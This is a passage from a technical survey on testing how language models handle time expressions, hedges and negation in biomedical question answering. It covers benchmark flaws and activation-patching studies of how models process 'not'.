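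Testers can edit dates in more ways than they can edit a single word. *Put the World Back* (2026) compares three ways of editing times, using basketball games and news events. The first replaces each time with its distance from a reference point, the second deletes all the times, and the third gives each event another event's time. In a patient description, the first edit could turn "March 3" and "March 10" into "day 0" and "day 7", and the answer to a question about how long the patient took to recover should stay the same. Swapping the two dates would reverse the order of events, so the answer to a question about that order should change.

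### Event order in research papers

Editing time expressions has little overall effect if the texts contain few of them. Hahn-Powell, Bell and colleagues (2016), in *This before That*, looked for them in biology papers. They labeled 1,000 pairs of biochemical events, such as one protein binding to another, by which event, if either, preceded the other. They counted an event as preceding another only if the second needed the result of the first, which is stricter than happening earlier. Fewer than 200 pairs qualified.

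A time expression can determine the order of two events. In "Following its phosphorylation, A binds with C", the phosphorylation (a chemical change to a protein) comes first. Replacing "following" with "prior to" would put the binding first. But such phrases were rare. Hand-written rules that looked for them and for other signs of order, such as "leads to", found only about 1% of the pairs in which one event preceded the other.

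Verb forms were even less useful. Tense places an event in the past, present or future, and aspect can mark it as completed. In "proteins bind a histone that has been phosphorylated", the verb forms show that the phosphorylation came first. Among 291 pairs with verbs, only one had a combination of tense and aspect that the rules could use, and the rules got it wrong. A test that edited tense or aspect in papers like these would therefore cover very few pairs.

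Trial abstracts and patient descriptions probably contain more time expressions than the molecular biology papers that Hahn-Powell and colleagues studied. The study also left out methods sections, where a trial report would say when patients received a drug. But even patient reports can lack clear timing. *CRAFT* (2026) introduces 5,347 vaccine reports without absolute dates, and 3,166 of them (59%) contain evidence that symptoms appeared in distinct stages.

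### ClinicalBench results by category

*ClinicalBench* has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. Its categories include the sequence and duration of events, the patient's current state, past conditions ("history") and changes between hospital stays. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy with none of the patient's notes and with all of them. The last column shows how often the benchmark's author, a physician, judged the reference answer less than fully correct.

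| Category | Questions | No notes | All notes | Faulty reference answers (number of checks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 40 | 7.5% | 82.5% | 50% (40) |
| Duration | 30 | 33.3% | 43.3% | 35% (20) |
| Current state | 50 | 26.0% | 18.0% | 57% (30) |
| History | 50 | 6.0% | 62.0% | 63% (30) |
| Change | 30 | 10.0% | 56.7% | 100% (31) |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 12.5% | 35.0% | 60% (40) |
| Negation | 110 | 44.5% | 85.5% | 50% (10) |
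| Family history | 30 | 3.3% | 56.7% | 30% (20) |
| Conditional | 20 | 0.0% | 45.0% | 45% (20) |

The physician checked nearly every question in the audit twice, once with each of two systems' answers, so 40 checks cover only about 20 questions.

Many of the faults occurred because the software that generated the reference answers misread the notes. It treated "history of heart failure" as a condition that had gone away, although doctors often use the phrase for a chronic one. In questions about change, it confused drugs given in the hospital with those prescribed at discharge. In questions about uncertainty, it confused doubt about the cause of a condition with doubt about whether the patient had it.

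Every reference answer checked in the change category was faulty, yet the benchmark's own retrieval system scored 96.7% there. That system also labels facts as present, absent or past, so it may have made the same mistakes as the software that produced the reference answers. The program that scored the answers looked for keywords, and it agreed with the physician only 54.2% of the time. In several categories, including current state and uncertainty, it did not check whether the model was affirming or denying a finding.

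The result for current state is the strangest, because Claude did worse with all the notes than with none. *ClinicalBench* attributes the low score to the difficulty of extracting facts from long records while reasoning about them. That could explain why the notes didn't help much, but it doesn't easily explain why they lowered the score. Faulty labels and keyword scoring may have contributed.

Even with perfect labels, low accuracy in a category would not show whether a model relies on a cue. A model could understand "before" and still get a sequence question wrong because it overlooked one of the events. Another could get the question right from the dates of the hospital stays without using "before". To measure reliance, a tester would have to edit the time expression itself.

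### Timing in reports of drug side effects

Experts use the Naranjo scale to judge how likely it is that a drug caused a side effect. One of its ten questions is about timing. The answers add up to a score that ranges from "doubtful" to "definite". *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) compared small medical models with two experts on 150 reports of suspected side effects.

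The researchers used the Naranjo scale to test two models, one of them with two prompts. Agreement with the experts was between 44% and 64% on whether the side effect appeared after the patient took the drug. The researchers report only ranges that also cover other questions, so the exact figures for timing are unclear. Agreement was above 80% on whether the side effect also appeared with a placebo, probably because few reports contain that information and the same answer is nearly always right.

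The published prompt makes the timing results hard to interpret. It describes "the adverse event of X after the administration of the drug Y", which states that the adverse event came after the drug. The next sentence swaps the letters, using X for the suspected drug and Y for the adverse event. If the researchers used this wording unchanged, it could have revealed the answer and confused the models.

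Heckmann and colleagues also noticed that the experts often answered "unknown" when a report was incomplete, while the models tended to give definite answers. The study did not edit any dates, so it can't show whether the models used them. To check this, a tester could use a prompt that doesn't mention the order of events, move the start of treatment to after the side effect, and see whether the answer changes.

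The prompt should also specify whether timing counts as evidence of a cause, since "a rash after starting the drug" can suggest one. In *Logic Sketch Prompting (LSP)*, Tripathi (2025) told three open models to accept only explicit phrases such as "caused by". The models missed many side effects described through timing, but they were following instructions, so these misses don't show that they overlook time expressions.

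### Experiments that change dates

Direct evidence about time expressions in biomedical question answering is sparse. The available experiments mostly change years, timestamps or dates attached to a document, and don't test a phrase such as "after surgery" in an abstract.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) varied the year in questions about treatment guidelines, pairing each year from 2000 to 2026 with a recommendation from either an old guideline or its replacement. A model with accurate knowledge should switch its answer once, in the year the new guideline replaced the old one. The models' answers followed several less consistent patterns, which the study interprets as a sign of unstable knowledge. These questions test a model's recall of guidelines, so they don't show how it uses a date in a supplied text.

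General-domain models respond to years in a question. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), shifting the year by ten years lowered the share of Llama 3.1's responses that contained the expected answer from 21.2% to 12.3%. Models can also respond to dates they should ignore. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) found that changing a page's publication date could change answers, as could an administrative date explicitly described as irrelevant. If the same happens in medicine, a model's interpretation of a laboratory result might depend on the date it was printed.

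*CLIR-Bench* is closer to clinical practice because its questions are about intensive care measurements, but its data are timestamped numbers, not sentences. Removing the timestamps lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Shuffling the measurements lowered it by 5.5 points, even though each measurement kept its timestamp and the correct answers stayed the same.

These losses are weak evidence of how the model uses time expressions, because its accuracy before the edits was only 25.0%, the same as guessing among four options. The models that changed their answers less than 1.2% of the time after relevant edits also scored close to chance. That test did not include the stronger GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 50.2% on the benchmark.

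The rates are also puzzling. For three of the four groups of models, only about 25% of answers stayed the same after irrelevant edits. Taken literally, irrelevant edits changed about three quarters of the answers, while relevant ones changed almost none. The researchers may have counted only correct answers, which would make the 1.2% figure much weaker evidence that the models ignored the edits.

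### Hedges and the answer "maybe"

"May", "suggests" and "possible" express different kinds of doubt. "Belquor may shorten hospital stays" leaves open whether the drug has that effect. "The results suggest that belquor shortens hospital stays" makes a claim but presents the evidence as less than conclusive. In a patient's notes, "possible pneumonia" means the doctor has neither confirmed nor ruled out the diagnosis.

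The statin paper showed that a hedge alone doesn't make "maybe" the correct answer in PubMedQA. The first two edits below test a hedge separately from a result that holds for only some patients. They assume the abstract also reports a statistically significant reduction in atrial fibrillation.

| Original | Edited | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results show that belquor reduces atrial fibrillation. | The results suggest that belquor reduces atrial fibrillation. | Does belquor reduce atrial fibrillation? | Stays "yes" |
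| Belquor reduced atrial fibrillation. | Belquor reduced atrial fibrillation in women but not in men. | Does belquor reduce atrial fibrillation? | Changes from "yes" to "maybe" |
| Hospital stays may be shorter with belquor. | Hospital stays were shorter with belquor. | Does the abstract state as a fact that stays were shorter? | Changes from "no" to "yes" |
| The patient has possible pneumonia. | The patient has confirmed pneumonia. | Has the doctor confirmed pneumonia? | Changes from "no" to "yes" |

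A model that treats hedges as a sign of "maybe" will get the first edited version wrong. It may also miss that the correct answer to the second is "maybe", since that version contains no hedge. PubMedQA leaves out each abstract's conclusion, where authors often hedge, so testers should count the remaining hedges before planning a large test.

Word lists from other fields can supply candidates for these edits. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". Its program ignores a listed word if any of the three words before it is a negation, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. But the hedge list includes every form of "appear", so in medical text it would also match "a rash appeared on the third day", where the word isn't a hedge.

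*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) provides a more suitable list of 42 common phrases, which a language model extracted from radiology reports. The researchers removed "difficult to assess" because it reflected the limits of the image more than doubt about a finding.

### Warnings, hedges and confidence

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added increasingly strong warnings to 500 MedMCQA questions. The mildest was that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest was that there might not be enough information for a definite diagnosis. Five models answered each question and gave a confidence level.

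Compared with no warning, accuracy never changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. With the strongest warning, average confidence fell by 1.1 to 4.1 points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to take the uncertainty into account. However, the questions still contained the same information, so a model that ignored the warning and kept its answer was behaving reasonably.

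The warnings also reduced the share of answers that were both wrong and highly confident, an effect the averages don't show. This share fell from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 made few such errors with or without a warning.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose it between 15.6% and 38.2% of the time. This option wasn't strictly true, since the question still contained the same information, and "none of the above" would have been fairer. Even so, a tester who adds a "cannot tell" option to a hedge test should first check that the model will choose it when the text clearly lacks the answer.

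A general warning is different from a hedge attached to a particular fact. Gourabathina and colleagues put hedges into the patient descriptions, and these did lower GPT-4o's accuracy. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result is a good reason to test hedges inside the evidence text.

Some systems rewrite a text before answering questions about it, which can remove the hedges. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that language models often dropped words such as "possible" when they rewrote clinical text, even though one model could classify the uncertainty with moderate accuracy when asked. The rewritten texts still had similarity scores of around 82%, so these scores were a poor way to detect that a possible diagnosis had become a definite one. As with overstated abstracts, the tester should check that the edit is still there after the rewriting.

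### Hedged and negated decisions in hospital notes

Elgaar and Amiri studied how well a program based on RoBERTa extracted medical decisions, such as prescribing a drug or telling a patient when to call a doctor, from discharge summaries. This task is extraction rather than question answering. They classed a decision as hedged or negated if it contained a word from the corresponding list. "Unlikely" was on both lists, so a decision containing it counted as both.

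The program found 37% of the hedged decisions and 48% of the others. It found 40% of the decisions with a negation cue and 49% of those without one. Neither hedging nor negation had a clear effect once the researchers accounted for the type of decision and other features of the text, so these gaps don't by themselves show that either kind of cue causes difficulty. After the adjustment, the estimate for negation changed direction, and its confidence interval included the possibility of no effect.

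Elgaar and Amiri suggest that the cues mainly reflect the type and style of a decision, because hedges and negations are common in advice to patients. Type alone is a weak explanation, since the program found 47.8% of advice decisions, about the same as its overall rate of 48%. Style seems to matter more. The program found 58% of the decisions with the smallest share of very common words, such as "the", and only 24% of those with the largest.

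Many of the misses were also partial, since the overall rate rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers accepted extracted passages that overlapped substantially with the correct one. To separate the effect of a hedge from that of style, a tester could change "may need surgery" to "needs surgery" in one decision and rerun the program on the same summary.

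## Tracing a cue's effect inside the model

Two models can fail to respond to the same 40% of negations for different reasons. In one, the word "not" might have no effect on the answer. In the other, it might make the correct answer more likely, but not likely enough to be chosen. The flip rates would be identical, but a developer would need to fix different things. Answer probabilities can show the partial shift in the second model, but not where in the model the effect of "not" arises or gets lost. To find that out, researchers change the model's internal state while it processes the text.

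### Layers, attention heads and neurons

A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Every token has a state, a long list of numbers that at first represents only the token itself. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this state, and then a part called the MLP, made up of neurons, transforms each token's state separately. The model calculates its answer from the state of the last token in the prompt, so the effect of "not" has to reach that token.

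### Activation patching on one "not"

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another to see whether the answer changes. A tester could use these two versions of a sentence from the belquor abstract, each followed by the question of whether serious bleeding was more common with the drug:

- Serious bleeding was **not** more common with belquor than with placebo.
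- Serious bleeding was **also** more common with belquor than with placebo.

Using "also" instead of deleting "not" keeps the versions the same length, so each token in one has a counterpart in the other. The tester then takes four steps:

1. Run the "not" version and save the state of every token at every layer.
2. Run the "also" version and record the scores of "yes" and "no".
3. Run the "also" version again, but replace one state, such as that of "common" at layer 10, with the saved state from the "not" version.
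4. Measure how far the scores have moved, then repeat with other tokens and layers.

The usual measure is the share of the original difference that the copied state brings back:

$$R = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{also}}}{G_{\text{not}} - G_{\text{also}}}$$

Here $G$ is the score of "no" minus the score of "yes". Suppose $G$ is 3 with "not" and −2 with "also", and copying the state of "common" from the input with "not" into the input with "also" raises $G$ from −2 to 1. Then $R$ is 3/5, or 0.6, which means this state carries much of the effect of "not". Copying in the other direction shows whether the answer "no" depends on that state.

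A high $R$ isn't always informative. The model calculates its answer only from the last token's state after the final layer, so copying that state always gives an $R$ of 1, however the model arrived at the answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also warns that results depend on the choice of prompts and measure, and that they show what contributes to an answer in one setup, not the model's whole method.

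### The route of "not" through Gemma

Yoon and colleagues found that models often repeat their answers when a question is negated. They used patching to see what happens inside four open models. Their main analysis covers Gemma 3-12B and 1,540 pairs of general-domain prompts in which the model handled the negation correctly. In a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?", they patched only the information passing from one group of words to another. They then measured how far this moved the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities toward its value in the paired prompt.

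| Route | Layers with the largest effect | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| "not" directly to the last token | – | 1.3% |
| "not" to category words ("the capital of") | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| Category words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6% |

Very little of negation's effect reaches the last token directly. Negation seems to change the states of other words, which then affect the last token. But the measurements come from separate experiments, so they don't prove that the information follows a single route in this order.

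Negation changed the model's internal state at the last token in a similar way whatever the question was about. The cosine similarity between each change and the average change reached 0.853, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average change from the state for negated prompts, the original answer, such as "Madrid", returned in up to 48.6% of cases. The table shows a test at one fixed layer in each model.

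| Model | Pairs | Original answer, nothing removed | Original answer, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 925 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 1,540 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 423 | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,304 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

Removing the direction had no effect in Llama at this layer, but that may be because of the choice of layer. In a separate test on two factual benchmarks, the researchers removed the direction ten layers earlier and throughout the answer, which moved the gap 21.0% of the way back. The same kind of test in Qwen moved it only 5.0% of the way. A shared direction for negation is therefore well supported in the two Gemma models and less well supported in the others.

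### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

To find the neurons involved, Yoon and colleagues multiplied each neuron's change under negation by the slope of the answer gap with respect to that neuron's activation. The result is similar to an attribution score for an input word, but for a neuron. The top 1% of neurons in the later layers (3,533 of 353,280) accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score. The effect was less concentrated among attention heads, where the top 1% accounted for 4.1% of the total.

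These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by resetting some of the components to their values without negation. Resetting the top 256 neurons moved the answer gap 24.7% of the way back, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Resetting five attention heads moved it 21.4% of the way back, compared with 2.1% for random heads. Resetting both sets moved it 35.2% of the way back, which leaves most of the effect of negation unexplained.

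The researchers describe three processes. Some attention heads attend less to the words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain". Others attend more to the words that name the category, so the answer is still a city. Certain neurons then favor a particular city, such as Paris, and tend to favor the same one whichever city the model should avoid.

The evidence that these neurons promote an alternative is mixed. Doubling their response to negation lowered the log-probability of the alternative by 1.06. The alternative still became more likely relative to the original answer, whose log-probability fell by 8.26.

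### Confident answers and weak suppression

This account explains how a model could fail on a negated question because it strongly favors the answer to the original question. Suppose negation lowers the score of "Madrid" by 3 relative to "Paris". The model switches to "Paris" if "Madrid" was ahead by 2 before negation, but still answers "Madrid" if it was ahead by 5, even though negation shifted the scores by the same amount.

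In the failures that Yoon and colleagues examined, the suppression was present but weaker. The share of one head's attention that went to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma 3-12B avoided the original answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated that answer. In 606 cases of repetition, doubling the neurons' response cut the repetition rate from 100% to 58.6%. Blocking the input that five suppression heads received from words like "Spain" cut the rate only to 94.9%, so the neurons seem to matter much more than these heads.

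The role of confidence is less certain. If strong retrieval of the original answer caused the failures, these heads should have supported that answer more strongly in the failures than in the successes. None of the four models showed any sign of this. Confidence and repetition are correlated, but this analysis doesn't show that one causes the other.

The researchers also designed a training method, ALiT, that requires a larger shift when the model is more confident in its original answer. It raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on the benchmark used for training and from 46.9% to 85.0% on five others. Unlike standard training, it didn't make the model give the same few answers to every negated question. But another comparison in the paper splits the cases by whether the original answer is also the model's top choice under negation. ALiT reaches only 67.1% and 40.2% in that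 comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figures. The paper doesn't test ALiT without the confidence adjustment, so we can't tell from the gains whether confidence was the problem.

### A competing account of negation errors

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute such errors to a different process. They gave six open models 648 general-domain prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether each model scored a correct word ("mammal") above a wrong one ("frog"). The models were right on 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the same prompts without negation. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the scores toward the correct word. This measure counts even tiny shifts, so it shows that the models responded to the negation but not that they nearly got the answer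 right.

Zhou and colleagues argue that attention heads in the later layers push the answer back toward words that often occur with "amphibian". When they stopped the last token from taking information from the rest of the prompt in those layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the starting layer that worked best on these same prompts, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

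They then asked whether models process "not gas" by suppressing "gas" or by building a representation closer to "solid". They translated the output of the attention heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B into the words it favored and disfavored. At least one of the ten most favored words fit the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples, and at least one of the ten most disfavored words was related to the negated concept in more than 30%. They concluded that building a new representation matters more than suppression. But many more words fit a phrase like "not in Asia" than relate to Asia, so chance matches could account for part of the difference.

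Both accounts can be right, because a weak correction is easier for other heads to override. Zhou and colleagues also found that information about "not" moves to other words in early layers. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether "not" came before the negated word, using only that word's state.

### Replaced names in causal questions

*Caliper* showed that models answer some causal questions less accurately when placeholders such as X1 replace the names. The placeholder version may lack information the model needs, or may contain it in a form the model fails to use. Yu (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Vernier*, using general-domain questions from CLadder.

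Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.5% of 200 questions correctly with the original names and 53.5% with placeholders. At a layer about four fifths of the way through the model, Yu copied the last token's state from the named version of each question into the placeholder version. Accuracy rose to 60.5%, and the answer matched the one from the named version in 97% of cases. When the state came from a random other question, the answers matched in only 68.5% of cases. With the state from the same question, the match rate was 99.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 98% for Llama-3.1-8B.

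Yu concludes that the placeholder version keeps the information but the model processes it differently. Patching can't establish this, because the copied state came from the version with names. The result shows that the last token's state already contains the answer by this depth. Copying the state from a random other question made the model give that question's answer 93% of the time. The procedure may also be faulty at the last layer, where copying the state should always reproduce the answer but did so for only 63.5% of questions in Qwen2.5-7B.

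Another test used a classifier trained to recognize, from the last token's state, which of 12 groups of names a question contained. Its accuracy on the placeholder versions rose from 48.0% to 69.5% after Qwen2.5-7B was trained further on both versions of other CLadder questions. This is evidence that the training did not work by erasing the story. But the classifier could recognize the story from the remaining words, such as "ringing", and its score doesn't measure whether the state contains the causal links.

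The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CLadder from 54.5% to 89.3% with placeholders and from 62.5% to 86.8% with names. Most of the placeholder questions must therefore contain enough information to be answered, which is expected because their numbers and causal statements are unchanged. The model may still have learned CLadder's surface patterns. The gap between the versions was also only about two points on a larger set of 1,000 CLadder questions, so there was little to explain. On CRASS, where placeholders remove facts that the reader needs, the gap was 34.0 points before the training and still 24.8 after it. Yu's explanation is therefore plausible for CLadder, but some of the loss on CRASS probably comes from missing information.

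Yu found no common direction to correct when names were replaced, unlike with negation in Gemma. Adding the average difference between the versions to the placeholder states did not change Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and more flexible corrections at that depth lowered it from 54% to 48%. The training also failed in some models. In Phi-3-mini, the gap closed mainly because accuracy with the original names fell from 58.5% to 55.0%.

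### Drug classes in two Llama models

Biomedical studies have used these methods, but not on cues such as "not". *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested stored knowledge of drug classes with two-option questions. In one pair, both questions offer ergotamine (option A) and araldite (option B), but one asks which is a vasoconstrictor (ergotamine) and the other asks which is a bronchoconstrictor (araldite). Of the two models tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 90% of such questions right and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, got 92% right.

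Copying the states of the class name changed the answer mainly when done in the first ten layers. The effect was strongest for tokens in the middle of the name. When the researchers patched the MLPs ten layers at a time, these tokens had an average maximum effect of 0.76, close to the 0.80 for the last token of the prompt. Patching a single MLP had very little effect.

Khwaja and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the early layers store knowledge about drug classes. But the states in the earliest layers still mostly represent the words themselves, so copying them is much like replacing "vasoconstrictor" in the text. The result may show when information about the class name reaches later tokens, rather than where the model stores knowledge about the drugs. The name's last token has a weak effect, possibly just because both names in the example end in "agents".

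The researchers also trained a classifier to tell opposing drug classes apart, such as alpha-agonists from alpha-antagonists. It succeeded even before the model's first layer when they summed the embeddings of all the tokens in a drug's name. At that point, a name has nearly the same embeddings in every prompt, so the classifier only had to recognize the name, and its success isn't evidence that the model knows what the drugs do.

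### Circuits for PubMedQA

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together account for how a model does a task. In the Brown University thesis *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) looked for one in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The test used 100 PubMedQA questions with "yes" or "no" answers and fewer than 400 tokens each. The comparison prompt omitted the abstract, so the circuit should show how the model uses it.

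Patching every connection would have taken too long, so Wang estimated each connection's effect from a gradient and kept those with the largest estimates. The thesis compares the original model with a version trained on PubMedQA's artificial questions. The two models shared 17 of their top 100 connections. Nearly all the MLPs appeared in both circuits, but the circuits shared only 28 attention heads, out of 55 in one and 56 in the other. Wang suggests that the MLPs' roles stay stable while training reassigns the heads, and that the trained model's more connected circuit is more efficient.

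The trained model's circuit may partly reflect a habit of answering "yes" rather than a better way of reading. The original model's accuracy was 63% with the abstracts and 48% without them, while the trained model's was 67% and 64%. The abstracts affected the trained model's scores but rarely changed its answers. It answered 99% of the "yes" questions correctly but often answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no", probably because most of its training labels were "yes". Removing a whole abstract also removes every cue at once, so the circuit can't show which components respond to a negation. Wang suggests altering important biomedical terms instead, and checking the estimates with real patching.

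### Components that matter on only one benchmark

Components found with one set of questions may not matter for another. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) used MedQA to find 38 to 66 influential neurons in each of six medical models. Replacing those neurons' outputs with average values lowered accuracy on MedQA by 6 to 28 percentage points. AlphaMed-8B had the largest drop, but its accuracy on MedMCQA didn't change and its accuracy on PubMedQA rose by 0.8 points.

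Shreyas and colleagues didn't repeat this with random neurons, so some of the losses on MedQA could come from a general disturbance to the models. That is unlikely to explain the result for AlphaMed-8B, because it should have lowered the model's other scores too. The neurons that Yoon and colleagues found with questions about capitals and colors may therefore have little to do with how a model processes "not" in a trial abstract.

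### From short prompts to abstracts

Patching requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can use it only on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The largest model that the negation studies analyzed internally has 12 billion parameters, and the strongest closed models may work differently. Most of the analysis by Yoon and colleagues covers cases where the model succeeded, which reveal little about its mistakes. Their prompts put the negation in the question rather than in the evidence, where it is usually one of hundreds of words in an abstract.

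A tester could begin to fill this gap with the belquor abstract and an open medical model, using both correct and incorrect answers. In the first pair of prompts, the bleeding sentence would contain "not" in one version and "also" in the other. In the second pair, the bleeding sentence would report more bleeding in both versions, but one would say "Hospital stays may not be shorter" and the other "Hospital stays may also be shorter". If copying states from the "not" version of the second pair also pushes the answer about bleeding toward "no", the model is reacting to the word wherever it appears.
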